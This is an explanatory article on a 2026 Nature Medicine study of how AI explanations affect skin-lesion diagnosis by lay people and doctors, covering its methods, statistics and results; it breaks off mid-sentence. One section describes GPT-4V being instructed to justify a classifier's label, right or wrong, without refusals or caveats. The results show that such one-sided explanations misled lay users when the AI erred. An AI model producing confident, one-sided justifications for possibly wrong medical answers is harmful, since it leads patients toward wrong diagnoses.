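# How User Expertise Changes the Benefits of Medical AI: The 2026 MIT Dermatology Study

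## AI aids for skin diagnosis and how they explain themselves

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, reports two experiments in which people diagnosed skin disease with the help of AI. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged photographs of moles. In the second, 153 primary care doctors named the diseases in photographs of a wider range of skin conditions. Both groups became more accurate with the AI's help. But on images that the AI got wrong, the lay people did worse with its help than without it, and their loss was largest when a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) explained the AI's answer in plain words. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's own account of the work, the lead author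 said these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy did not measurably fall when the AI was wrong.

The lead author, Xuhai "Orson" Xu, is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics at Columbia University. The senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the work became widely known as an MIT study through the university's press release, Zewe (2026), *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The 24 authors include several dermatologists. In December 2025, the team posted an earlier version, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, as a preprint, a manuscript made public before journal publication. The preprint's participant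 numbers match those in the journal abstract, which Stanford University carries in its list of staff publications.

### Why skin disease

Skin disease suits this research because diagnosis usually starts with appearance. A doctor may then ask about the patient's history, feel the lesion (an abnormal patch or growth) or send a sample to a laboratory. A photograph captures much of the lesion's appearance, so a researcher can show the same picture to a lay person, a doctor and a computer program, and check each answer against a diagnosis that experts have already settled.

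Dermatologists are also scarce, which creates a practical need for these aids. Freeman and colleagues surveyed dermatology leaders in 158 countries and found an average of 2.66 dermatologists per 100,000 people, according to Practical Dermatology's *Global Study Maps Wide Disparities in Access to Dermatologic Care* (2026). Low-income countries averaged 0.37. Using data from countries that reported adequate access, the researchers roughly estimated that 5.63 per 100,000 is enough. Even high-income countries averaged less than that, at 5.05. *An Analysis of Trends of United States Dermatology Clinician Workforce* (Burshtein, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a US density of 3.7 in 2023, below a suggested 4. Other clinicians therefore do much of the work. Freeman's respondents cited primary care doctors as often as dermatologists as the main clinicians treating skin disease.

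Doctors and the public already have AI tools for diagnosing skin conditions. Xu and colleagues mention two devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, Nevisense and DermaSensor. Nevisense measures electrical impedance in the skin and DermaSensor measures scattered light, so neither works from an ordinary photograph. In England, DERM, a program from the London company Skin Analytics, reads images of lesions after a doctor has referred the patient for suspected cancer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that all 18 National Health Service trusts in the South East region would start using DERM from autumn 2026, and that when DERM rates a lesion as harmless, the health service can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at it. In the *Nature Medicine* experiments, by contrast, a person always made the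 final decision.

The public can use image search such as Google Lens, chatbots, or the skin cancer detection apps covered in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). In *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (2026), Google researchers Sayres and Liu report that a third of adults now use AI for health information and that people have particular trouble finding the right information about skin.

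### Moles, melanomas and the ABCDE rule

A mole, known medically as a nevus (plural nevi), is a harmless growth that forms when melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment, cluster together. Melanoma is a cancer of those same cells, which is partly why the two can look alike. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*, most adults have between 10 and 40 common moles, which are usually round or oval and less than about 5 millimetres wide.

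Doctors teach the public to tell the two apart with the ABCDE rule. In AAD's *What to look for*, a guide from the American Academy of Dermatology, the letters stand for:

- Asymmetry: one half of the spot is unlike the other.
- Border: the edge is irregular, scalloped or poorly defined.
- Color: the shade varies from one area to the next.
- Diameter: melanomas are usually more than 6 millimetres across at diagnosis, about the width of a pencil eraser, though they can be smaller.
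- Evolving: the spot is changing, or looks different from the person's other spots.

The ABCDE rule can give someone a reason to see a doctor, but it cannot settle a diagnosis. For example, according to the National Cancer Institute's *dysplastic nevus* entry, a dysplastic nevus is often larger than a common mole, has an irregular border and can contain several colours. It is not cancer, although it may develop into melanoma. Someone can therefore apply the first four letters correctly and still flag a benign spot. Neither a person nor a machine can judge the fifth, which stands for evolution, from a single photograph.

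Telling melanoma from nevus is a choice between two answers, but doctors more often face an open question. They answer it with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they see, with the most likely first. For a ring-shaped red rash on the leg, the list might be Lyme disease, then ringworm, then pityriasis rosea (a scaly rash that usually clears by itself). The doctors in the second experiment had to produce such lists.

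### From a photograph to a confidence score

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network processes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to more complicated patterns. Near the end, the network reduces the picture to a list of hundreds of numbers, called a feature vector, and uses it to compute a score for each label. Engineers train the network on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights so that the correct label tends to score higher.

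A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into percentages. If melanoma scores 2.0 and nevus 1.0, melanoma's share is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0), or about 73%, which leaves 27% for nevus. The program displays the label with the larger share as its prediction and that share as its confidence.

The percentages always add up to 100% across the labels on the list, so a classifier whose only labels are melanoma and nevus will label a wart as one or the other, possibly with a high percentage. A figure of 73% doesn't guarantee that the program is right in 73% of such cases. That depends on how the program was trained, and someone has to check it against real diagnoses.

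The AI also gives no reason for its figure. It computes the figure using millions of weights, and even its engineers cannot work out a line of reasoning from them, so such systems are often called black boxes. *Explainable AI* refers to methods that present an AI's answer with an explanation or supporting evidence, in the hope that users will know when to trust it. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images*, a review of programs that estimate how deep a melanoma has grown, gives another reason for using these methods: clinicians are less willing to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

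### One mole under four kinds of help

Suppose someone has a flat mole on their forearm, 7 millimetres across, with an uneven edge, mid-brown on one side and almost black on the other. It is a dysplastic nevus, but the classifier misclassifies it, giving the scores from the example above. What the person sees next depends on which of four kinds of help the software offers.

With the *prediction only*, the screen shows the photograph and one line of text, "melanoma, 73%." Xu and colleagues call this the Basic condition. It requires no computation beyond running the classifier. The user learns that the classifier rates melanoma as likely but not certain, and has to look for the reasons in the photograph.

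A *heat map* is a second copy of the photograph overlaid with transparent colour, commonly red for the areas that counted most towards the prediction and blue for those that counted little. On this mole the red might lie over the dark side and its edge. The study used GradCAM, the usual method, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced. A late layer of the network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The program weights each grid by how strongly the melanoma score would respond to a small change in it, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph. The map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th grid and αₖ is the average, over the cells of that grid, of the derivative of the melanoma score.

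These grids are coarse. In many common networks, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gets a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, so the map's colouring is too blurred to trace a lesion's border. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, also criticises the maps for marking broad regions. The map also does not show what mattered in the place it marks, so the user has to guess whether it was the lesion's colour, its ragged outline, or something else such as a hair.

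*Similar images* are photographs of other people's skin, taken from a library of diagnosed cases. The user might see three dark, irregular spots, each labelled melanoma, and could compare them with the one on the forearm. Engineers call this content-based image retrieval (CBIR). *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* recounts that early versions for skin lesions matched written annotations, and later ones matched colours and shapes. Current versions compare the feature vectors that neural networks produce. The program calculates the angle between the new photograph's vector and each library image's vector, and picks the images with the smallest angles.

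The images a user sees depend on which part of the library the program searches. If it searches everything, the closest matches to this mole might be two melanomas and a nevus, and the mixture would be a reason for caution. In the study, the program retrieved only images with the same diagnosis as its prediction. A user given a wrong prediction of melanoma would therefore see only melanomas, even if many harmless moles in the library looked more like the one in question.

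The *written explanation* is a few lines of prose or bullet points from an LLM. For this mole, it might describe two halves that don't match, an uneven border, and colour that runs from brown to nearly black. The software sends the photograph and the classifier's label to an LLM that accepts images, with an instruction to give the reasons for that label. The LLM then generates text that fits both the picture and the instruction.

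So one system makes the diagnosis and a separate one explains it. In the study, the language model received the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and only had to justify it. All three statements about the imagined mole are accurate, and three letters of the ABCDE rule seem to support the diagnosis. But the statements would be just as accurate if the diagnosis were "dysplastic nevus".

The two most common explanation methods in dermatology are heat maps and images similar to the one being diagnosed, according to a survey that Xu and colleagues cite. Written explanations arrived with recent language models. Researchers disagree about how well any of these methods reflects what drove a prediction.

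### Ways of relying on an answer

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, as when someone with a harmless mole believes an AI aid that calls it melanoma. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice, as when someone ignores a correct warning of melanoma because the spot does not hurt. Which error does more harm depends on the case. A false alarm may lead to an anxious week and an unnecessary biopsy, whereas a melanoma that someone mistakes for a mole keeps growing.

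*Deference* means following the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. We can't identify it from a single case, because a person who agrees with the AI may have looked carefully and reached the same view. Someone who gives the AI's answer for twelve moles in a row, including the two it got wrong, has probably deferred. Deferring can be reasonable, since a person who would be right 65% of the time alone gains 20 percentage points by always copying an AI that is right 85% of the time, though they also repeat all of its mistakes.

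*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgment or over contrary evidence. For example, a doctor decides that a mole is benign, then reads "melanoma, 73%" and drops the first opinion without looking at the skin again. Automation bias can cause deference, which is a pattern of behaviour, but people can also defer because they have carefully judged that the program is more accurate than they are.

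*Calibration* is the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. Someone who claims to be 80% sure about each of ten moles is well calibrated if they are right about eight, and overconfident if they are right about five. An explanation can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. For example, two people may both wrongly answer "melanoma" for the same mole, but the one who read three fluent reasons for the AI's prediction may be much more confident than the one who saw only the prediction.

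## How the two experiments were run

Xu and colleagues ran both experiments online in 2024, with lay people from 20 March to 1 May and with doctors from 10 June to 3 September. The figures below come from their preprint, which describes the method in detail.

### A lay person's session

Lay participants came from Facebook groups and Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Their session began with a short lesson on melanoma and the ABCDE rule, two practice questions with explained answers, and a tutorial on the AI and its explanations. So although they had no medical training, they were better prepared than most people who photograph a mole at home.

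Participants then saw twelve photographs. For each one, they chose melanoma or nevus and rated their confidence, and they could hover over the picture to magnify it. Everyone judged each photograph twice. In the human-first order, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could keep or change their answer. In the AI-first order, the AI's diagnosis was on the screen from the start and disappeared after the first answer. Participants then reviewed the photograph and answered again. The researchers added this second review so that both orders involved the same number of decisions.

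The session also included an attention-check question and questionnaires on participants' backgrounds, trust in AI and opinions of the explanations. The researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than 5 minutes per image, which left 623 people.

### A doctor's session

The researchers recruited doctors through local networks at Boston Medical Center and Stanford University and four online platforms with medical members (Centaur Lab, MedShr, Pathway and XPC). After instructions and a practice case, the doctors also went through 12 photographs in two rounds, in one of the same two orders.

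The doctors had a much harder task because they were given no options to choose from. For each photograph, they typed up to three diagnoses, with auto-completion from a list of 445 entries, and rated their confidence. They also stated whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist, for a biopsy, both or neither. The researchers wanted the task to resemble telehealth, or a patient sending a photograph through a clinic's messaging system.

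Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases:

- Atopic dermatitis, the most common kind of eczema.
- Pityriasis rosea, a scaly rash.
- Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread and that often begins with a ring-shaped rash.
- Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (CTCL), a rare cancer of white blood cells that appears in the skin and can look like eczema.

The team picked these four because they had the widest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin in an experiment Groh and colleagues published in 2024. The four are not a typical sample of what a primary care doctor sees, so a doctor's score on them doesn't reliably show their everyday accuracy.

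After filtering, 153 primary care doctors remained. The preprint's abstract describes them as experienced, but its statistical tables have a category for doctors with less than a year of experience. The same tables include an estimated effect for doctors under 18, so at least one entry is presumably a mistake.

Another 320 participants were medical students, who did the same task as the doctors. Besides having different training, the lay people and the doctors saw different diseases, answered in different ways and got help from different AI models. If doctors resist the AI's errors better than lay people do, the reason could be the task. A difference between students and doctors is better evidence that expertise matters, because the two groups did the same task with different amounts of training. This comparison is still not an experiment on expertise, because researchers can't randomly assign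 people's medical training.

### Eight groups in each experiment

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, which combined four forms of help (prediction only, heat map, similar images or written explanation) with two orders. Participants stayed in the same group for all 12 images, so comparing heat maps with written explanations, for example, means comparing different people. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but small groups can still differ by chance.

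Some of these groups were small. An even split would put about 78 lay people in each group but only about 19 doctors. Accuracy with and without the AI's help can be compared only in the human-first groups, because people in the AI-first groups never answered without it. With an even split, that comparison would include about 77 doctors in total, and about 19 for any one form of help.

### How the researchers set the AI's accuracy

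The team trained and tested its classifiers on 108,585 images from 16 collections, most of them public. For the lay people's experiment, it drew 82 images from this pool, half melanomas and half nevi, so about 91 people judged each image on average. For the doctors' experiment, the preprint gives a total of 182 images, but its counts for each disease add up to 282.

The predictions were real outputs from the trained classifiers, but the researchers controlled which images people saw. Each lay person saw 10 images the AI had classified correctly and 2 it had misclassified, so the AI was right 83.3% of the time. For doctors, the AI's expected accuracy was 79.2%, or 9.5 images out of 12.

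Fixing the number of AI errors at two in 12 images gives lay people a similar experience and ensures that all of them see the errors the study is about. If the AI were right 85% of the time and chance decided which images each person saw, about one person in seven would see no errors in 12 images, while others would see four or five. The drawback is that each lay person contributes only two AI-wrong cases, so their accuracy on those cases can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers can estimate how a group responds to errors, but they learn little about any individual.

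The chosen accuracy was close to what the classifier had achieved in testing for the lay people, but far higher for the doctors. Accuracy here means *balanced accuracy*, which is the share of correct answers for each disease, averaged across the diseases. This prevents a model from scoring well just by favouring a common label. Of the 8,254 images the team used to test the main classifier for the doctors' experiment, 7,558 were labelled "other". A program that always answered "other" would be right on 92% of the images but would never identify any of the four main diseases, so its balanced accuracy over the five labels would be 20%.

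| Classifier | Number of labels | Balanced accuracy in testing | Random guessing | Accuracy that participants saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people: melanoma or nevus | 2 | 85.0% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Doctors: four main diseases or "other" | 5 | 47.8% | 20% | 79.2% (both doctors' classifiers together) |
| Doctors: which other disease | 30 | 14.1% | 3.3% | |

The doctors' AI worked in two steps. The main classifier chose between the four diseases and "other". If it chose "other", a second classifier chose among 30 further conditions. The second classifier's score of 14.1% is unstable because it is a balanced average, which gives each condition the same weight, and three of the 30 conditions had only one test image each, while basal cell carcinoma had 1,474. Still, nothing suggests that the second classifier was accurate. The main classifier's score of 47.8% is more reliable. On an equal mix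 of the four diseases, it would give a doctor about six wrong answers in 12, while the doctors in the experiment saw two or three wrong answers.

In Zewe's press release, Ghassemi explains the lay people's improvement partly by saying the team was "able to train very good AI models for this setting". That is fair for moles, but the doctors' AI was good only because the researchers had picked images on which a mediocre one did well. The doctors' average improvement therefore estimates how much an AI with about 79% accuracy might help them, if its errors were like these, rather than how much this AI would help them in a clinic. This problem affects the comparisons between forms of help less, since the AI's expected accuracy was the same for every group of doctors. But doctors who caught the AI making six errors out of 12 might have trusted it less afterward, whatever explanation came with it.

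The team also trained the classifiers for similar accuracy on light and dark skin, and balanced the images by skin tone.

### How GPT-4V wrote the explanations

GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text, generated the written explanations. It was given each photograph with the classifier's label, right or wrong, and was asked only to justify that label.

Xu and colleagues print the full prompts. In the prompt for lay people, they instructed GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, skip any letter without visual evidence, and base everything on the particular image. They also told it to be as brief as possible, use bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else. The prompt for doctors was nearly the same, but it left out the ABCDE rule and described the reader as a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. It also described the image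 as showing an inflammatory disease, which is wrong for CTCL, a cancer.

In both prompts, the researchers forbade refusals and said the images "won't be used for medical advice". Chatbots at the time often declined to interpret medical photographs or added warnings to their answers, and the researchers needed an explanation for every image. But these instructions also removed most of the ways a language model could express doubt. Suppose the classifier labels a harmless mole as melanoma, and the picture shows an uneven border but an even colour and a symmetrical shape. Under the prompt, GPT-4V should mention the border and leave out the colour and shape, since neither supports the diagnosis. The instructions don't let it add that the evidence is mixed or that a harmless mole is more likely.

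The experiments measured how people respond to a one-sided case for an answer that someone else has already chosen. An ordinary chatbot that is sent a photograph instead forms its own diagnosis, may list alternatives, and may recommend seeing a doctor. The study doesn't show whether such a chatbot would be more or less misleading than the explanations it tested.

The written explanations for lay people may also have had an advantage over the other forms of help, because they applied the ABCDE rule, which participants had just learned, to the picture in front of them. Participants who saw a heat map or a set of similar images had to make that connection themselves. Each set had three images, two with the same skin tone as the photograph and one with the opposite skin tone.

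### Rating the explanations

An explanation can be poor even when the diagnosis is right. A heat map might highlight healthy skin beside the mole, or a written explanation might mention a colour that isn't there. To study this, three dermatologists scored the heat maps, similar images and written explanations for how informative and correct they were, and the researchers classed each one as high or low quality. The rating was separate from the AI's accuracy, so a wrong diagnosis could come with a high-quality explanation, like the accurate description of the dysplastic nevus in the earlier example.

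The dermatologists often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement among three or more raters is *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The preprint reports values of 0.42 and 0.37. If each rater had judged half the explanations good and half bad, chance agreement would be 50%, and these values would mean that two raters agreed about 71% and 69% of the time, respectively.

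The experts' disagreement makes the quality labels noisy. Different raters would have labeled some of the "low quality" explanations "high quality", which tends to blur any real difference between the two categories. If participants respond the same way to both categories, they may be unable to tell good explanations from bad, but the noisy labels may also be part of the reason.

### What the statistics measure

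Most of the study's results come from *linear mixed models*, which account for answers being related to each other. Each participant gave 24 answers, and someone who is good at the task will tend to do well on all of them. Answers about the same picture are also alike. For example, almost everyone gets an obvious melanoma right. The ordinary way to compare two averages assumes that every answer is independent, so it would treat 24 answers from one person as if they came from 24 people, and researchers would be too sure of their results. *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer* describes the same problem in an experiment where 398 people judged the same 20 foods.

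A mixed model deals with this by splitting the influences on accuracy into two kinds. *Fixed effects* are the ones the researchers want to measure or adjust for, such as the AI's help or the participant's age. *Random effects* absorb the differences between the particular people or pictures that happened to be in the study. The simplest is the random intercept, which, as *Translational methods in biostatistics* explains, records how far each person's own level lies above or below the average. With two forms of help, a simple version would be:

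accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × written + β₃ × (AI × written) + bᵢ + error

"AI" is 0 before the participant sees the AI's answer and 1 afterwards. "Written" is 1 for people who get written explanations and 0 for those who get only the prediction. The random intercept for participant i is bᵢ. Suppose the prediction-only group rises from 70% to 75%, and the written-explanation group from 69% to 77%. Then β₀ is 70, the prediction-only group's starting point, and β₁ is 5, that group's gain. β₂ is −1, since the written-explanation group started one point lower. β₃ is 3, because the written-explanation group gained 8 points instead of 5.

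β₃ is called the *interaction*, and an interaction test checks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would easily explain. Without such a test it's easy to misread results. Say one group gains 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1 to 9, and another gains 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. The first gain is statistically significant and the second is not, because its interval includes zero. It is tempting to conclude that the first form of help works and the second doesn't. But the difference between them is only 2 points, with an interval from roughly −4 to 8, so the data are compatible with no difference at all.

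The claim that written explanations help lay people more when the AI is right and hurt them more when it is wrong depends on an interaction of this kind. The outcome is the change in a person's accuracy after seeing the AI's answer. In a hypothetical example, people who see only the prediction gain 5 points on images the AI gets right and lose 10 on images it gets wrong, a gap of 15. People who also see written explanations gain 8 and lose 17, a gap of 25. The interaction is the 10-point difference between these gaps. It measures how much more people's accuracy depends on the AI being right when they see a written explanation. It can be significant even if neither the 3-point difference in gains nor the 7-point difference in losses is significant by itself.

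The tasks were so different that the researchers had to analyse the two experiments in separate models, and no interaction test compares the lay people directly with the doctors. The claim that the two groups respond differently is therefore a judgment based on comparing the two sets of results, with the medical students as supporting evidence.

Xu and colleagues adjusted their results for age, gender, race and experience with skin disease or AI. For doctors, they also adjusted for years in medicine and scores on tests of open-mindedness and critical thinking. Their tables list these fixed effects but not the random ones, so it is unclear whether the models account for differences between pictures as well as between people. This matters for the cases where the AI was wrong, because they may involve few pictures. If the AI's error rate across the 82 mole images matched its rate in each session,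 all of these cases for lay people came from about 14 photographs, and a few unusually deceptive moles could strongly affect the results. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, recommend treating both participants and stimuli as sources of random variation when a result is meant to hold beyond the stimuli tested.

The preprint also reports dozens of comparisons without mentioning a correction for their number. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. About one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will fall below 0.05 by chance. A p-value of 0.03 in a long table is therefore weak evidence, while one below 0.001 would remain significant after most corrections.

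### Limits that the authors state

The researchers acknowledge that doctors normally have more information than a photograph provides. Participants did not know the patient's age, gender or circumstances, and doctors could not ask about symptoms or examine the skin. Lay people had to choose between melanoma and nevus, but in real life they may instead need to decide whether a spot is worrying enough to show to a doctor. Mistaking a nevus for melanoma counted as an error in the experiment, but at home the same caution might lead someone to make a sensible appointment.

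The researchers also note that 12 images per person may be too few to reveal individual patterns, and that the results are specific to the classifiers and explanation methods they used. Heat maps and similar images depend on what a classifier has learned, so another classifier would produce different ones, which might be more or less useful.

The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone in the written explanations, and that language models produce different text each time they run. They generated each explanation once and did not select or improve any. They do not assume that the effects will hold for more advanced models. *Nature Medicine* published the paper more than two years after the lay participants read GPT-4V's explanations.

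## Results for lay people

With the AI's help, lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, or from about 8.4 to 9.1 correct answers out of 12. The rise of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.4) is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures and those below come from the preprint by Xu and colleagues. The figures for written explanations match the rounded ones from the published study that the lead author gave Columbia DBMI.

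### Fewer false alarms, but no more melanomas caught

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles (nevi). Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi (interval 9.1 to 13.2) and by 0.5 points on melanomas (interval −1.2 to 2.3, p = 0.553). The pool of photographs was split evenly between the two conditions, so the overall gain is roughly the average of these two changes.

Participants had only two answers to choose from, so every error was either a false alarm on a nevus or a missed melanoma. The AI prevented about one false alarm for every nine nevi, but it did not measurably help people find more cancers. Describing participants as "more accurate at telling melanomas from moles" is therefore true but could easily mislead readers.

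One possible reason is that participants were already suspicious after a lesson on the warning signs of melanoma. Many harmless moles show some of those signs. According to *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification*, the ABCDE rule is thought to overestimate the risk of cancer in people with many atypical moles. An AI that disagrees with an over-suspicious person will mostly correct false alarms.

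The average could also hide opposite effects, with the AI helping people catch some melanomas and leading them to dismiss others. Suppose the AI identified five melanomas out of six. If people's accuracy rose by 4 points on each of those five and fell by 17 points on the sixth, the average increase would be 0.5 points.

### Gains and losses with each form of help

| Form of help | Change on all images | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
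|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The changes are in percentage points, and the last column is a calculation from the two before it.

All four forms of help raised average accuracy (p < 0.001 for each). With all four, people also lost more on an image the AI got wrong than they gained on an image it got right, as Ghassemi points out in the press release by Zewe. They still came out ahead because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. For written explanations, the average change over 12 images is:

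(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = (134 − 42.2) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

For the prediction only, the same calculation gives (86 − 29.2) / 12 ≈ 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding.

People may have been more willing to switch to a correct diagnosis than to an incorrect one, even though their accuracy fell more when the AI was wrong than it rose when the AI was right. Suppose they started with 70% accuracy on both kinds of image. When the AI was right, only 30 answers in 100 could improve, so a gain of 13.4 points would fix 45% of them. When the AI was wrong, 70 answers in 100 could get worse, so a loss of 21.1 points would spoil 30% of them. On these figures, people kept some ability to tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. The contrast is probably smaller in reality, because images that a classifier gets wrong are often hard for people too. If people started at 50% on those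 images, the shares fixed and spoiled would be 51% and 42%.

The overall results in the table don't support ranking the types of AI assistance. Written explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points more than the prediction alone did, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.102). The advantages of similar images (1.5 points, p = 0.385) and heat maps (0.7 points, p = 0.725) are even less certain.

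### How accurate the AI has to be

These results depend on an AI that was right 83.3% of the time. To see what might happen with a worse one, let p be the share of images it gets right, G the gain in accuracy on those images, and L the loss on the others. The average change is pG − (1 − p)L, which is zero when:

p = L / (G + L)

For written explanations, this break-even point is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) = 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%. For predictions alone, it is 14.6 / 23.2, or about 63%. Below these accuracies, people would do better without the AI.

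The break-even points are close because written explanations increased the gains and the losses by similar proportions, 56% and 45%. If the AI were right half the time, people would lose about 3 points with the prediction only and about 4 with written explanations. If it were right 90% of the time, they would gain about 6 and 10 points, respectively.

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by a further 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. It therefore gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%, of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that written explanations help on average with any AI good enough to be worth using, which the phrase "double-edged sword" can obscure. However, the differences may be partly due to chance.

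All these calculations assume that people would react to each right or wrong answer in the same way if the AI's overall accuracy changed, but they might not. Someone who notices several obvious mistakes may start ignoring the AI. If that shrank the gains and losses by the same proportion, the break-even point would not change, because it depends only on their ratio. But a worse AI would also make different mistakes, including on moles that most people judge correctly by themselves, where a wrong diagnosis could lead more people to change a right answer to a wrong one. If the loss per wrong diagnosis were 30 points instead of 21.1, the break-even point for written explanations would rise to 30 / 43.4, or about 69%.

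The 61% break-even point also applies only to a choice between two answers, where guessing is right half the time. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 biopsied lesions, and each model diagnosed 42% of them correctly. There were six possible diagnoses, so guessing would have scored about 17%. The lesions were also unusually hard to diagnose, since a clinician had been worried enough about each one to have it biopsied. We could compare an AI's accuracy with the break-even point only if we tested it on the same kind of choice and the same kind of pictures.

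### A missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm

The break-even calculation counts every error equally. Two programs could each misjudge 20 spots out of 100, one only by calling harmless moles melanoma and the other only by calling melanomas harmless. If both give written explanations, the loss of 21.1 points means that about four more people in 20 would answer wrongly than without help. Those four people would have a false alarm with the first program and would dismiss a cancer with the second.

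A delay can be fatal because melanoma spreads. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance* reports that five-year survival in the US, relative to people without the cancer, is 100% for melanomas that haven't spread, 76% for those that have reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% for those in distant parts of the body.

Dermatologists don't weigh the errors equally either. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, they drew up a table of rewards and penalties that depended on the type of skin cancer, which the researchers used to train a classifier. It caught 79.5% of melanomas, significantly more than the version without the table, mainly by recognising melanomas that the earlier version had misclassified as nevi.

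The lay people's results are harder to judge if a missed melanoma counts for more than a false alarm. The best estimate is that the AI's help spared people 11.1 false alarms per 100 nevi without causing them to miss any more melanomas, which is an improvement under any weighting. But the interval for melanomas includes as many as 1.2 more missed per 100. If that were the true figure, and melanomas and nevi were equally common, people would avoid about nine false alarms for each additional melanoma they missed. Anyone who considers a missed melanoma more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm would reject that tradeoff.

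The experiment used equal numbers of nevi and melanomas, but *Benign Nevi Mimicking Melanoma* describes nevi as far more common. If people photographed 99 nevi for every melanoma, the same pessimistic figures would mean about 900 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. So the experiment's even split probably understates the benefit of fewer false alarms. Researchers would need to test such an AI on many more melanomas to find out whether it causes people to miss cancers.

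### Copying the AI would have scored higher

The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images, so anyone who always gave its answer would have scored 83.3%. Participants averaged 75.8%, a gain of 6.1 points, which is less than half the 13.6 points they would have gained by always copying the AI.

People rejected good advice as well as accepting bad advice. With the AI's help, they still made an average of 2.9 errors in 12 images. The AI made only two errors per person, so at most two of their errors could have come from following it, and at least 0.9 must have come from rejecting a correct diagnosis.

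The true number is probably higher. If people started at about 70% accuracy on both kinds of image, after seeing the AI's answers they were right on about 8.1 of the 10 AI-right images and 1.1 of the 2 AI-wrong images. They would have rejected nearly two of the AI's correct diagnoses and accepted about one of its wrong ones. Zewe attributes lay people's improvement largely to deference, and their accuracy did fall when the AI was wrong. But in this experiment, they seem to have lost more correct answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much.

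Copying the AI's answers isn't necessarily good advice for someone at home, because users of a consumer app rarely know how accurate it is on pictures like theirs. Participants would have scored perfectly if they had followed the AI whenever it was right and overruled it whenever it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues looked for clues about when to rely on each by picking out the images where people and the AI differed most. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the signs were atypical or the picture contained something unexpected. These are selected examples from both experiments, so they suggest hypotheses to test rather than a rule for users to follow.

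### Whether written explanations made people follow the AI more

There were only two possible answers, so people were right whenever they agreed with a correct AI or disagreed with an incorrect one. Changes in accuracy therefore give the changes in agreement with the AI. Written explanations raised agreement by 13.4 points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong, an average of 14.7 points over the 12 images. The prediction alone, without an explanation, raised agreement by an average of 9.6 points, about two-thirds as much.

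The remaining third is the evidence that written explanations have their own effect. The main test is the interaction between the form of help and whether the AI was right. The change in people's accuracy was worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right, by 23.2 points with the prediction only and by 34.5 points with written explanations. The difference of 11.3 points is statistically significant (β = −0.113, 95% confidence interval −0.216 to −0.010, p = 0.032).

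The direct comparisons with the prediction only are not significant:

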